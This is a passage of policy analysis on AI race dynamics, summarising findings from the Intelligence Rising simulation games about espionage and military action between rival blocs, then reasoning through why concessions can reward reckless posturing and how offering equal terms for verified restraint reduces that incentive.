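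In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as governments and AI companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winning bloc from deploying its AI.

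These players did not yield to a rival that was about to win, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. But the threat of attack had not stopped the leader from racing, so deterrence had already failed when the losing side used force. In most games, players spied on each other, and they often stole AI models or secrets. Even when they agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and often practiced deception. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, and the organizers came to see a promise to respect each other's independence as critical. This assurance makes losing the race less frightening.

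The findings come from three organizers' recollections rather than a count of what happened in each game. Players also risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so they may attack more readily than real governments would. MIRI reports a different pattern from a few other simulations, in which the United States and China continually sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down.

### The price of a concession

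Almost any concession that ends one contest can encourage another. If A yields, shares the prize or gives up its project under threat of attack, rivals may conclude that looking reckless works. MIRI notes that states have reason to resist blackmail aimed at gaining inspections, even though the inspections might make everyone safer.

Suppose a developer loses 0.5 by looking reckless, because staff and customers leave, and gains 1 if A makes a concession. Looking reckless is then worthwhile only if A is more than 50% likely to concede. If one public concession raises rivals' estimate of that likelihood from 40% to 60%, looking reckless becomes worthwhile for all of them, including those that had been cautious.

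A can reduce this incentive by rewarding verified restraint instead of an end to threats. If A offers money or technology only to a developer that has been racing, others have a reason to start racing to be paid to stop. A should therefore offer the same terms to every developer that accepts inspection, including those that paused before receiving an offer.
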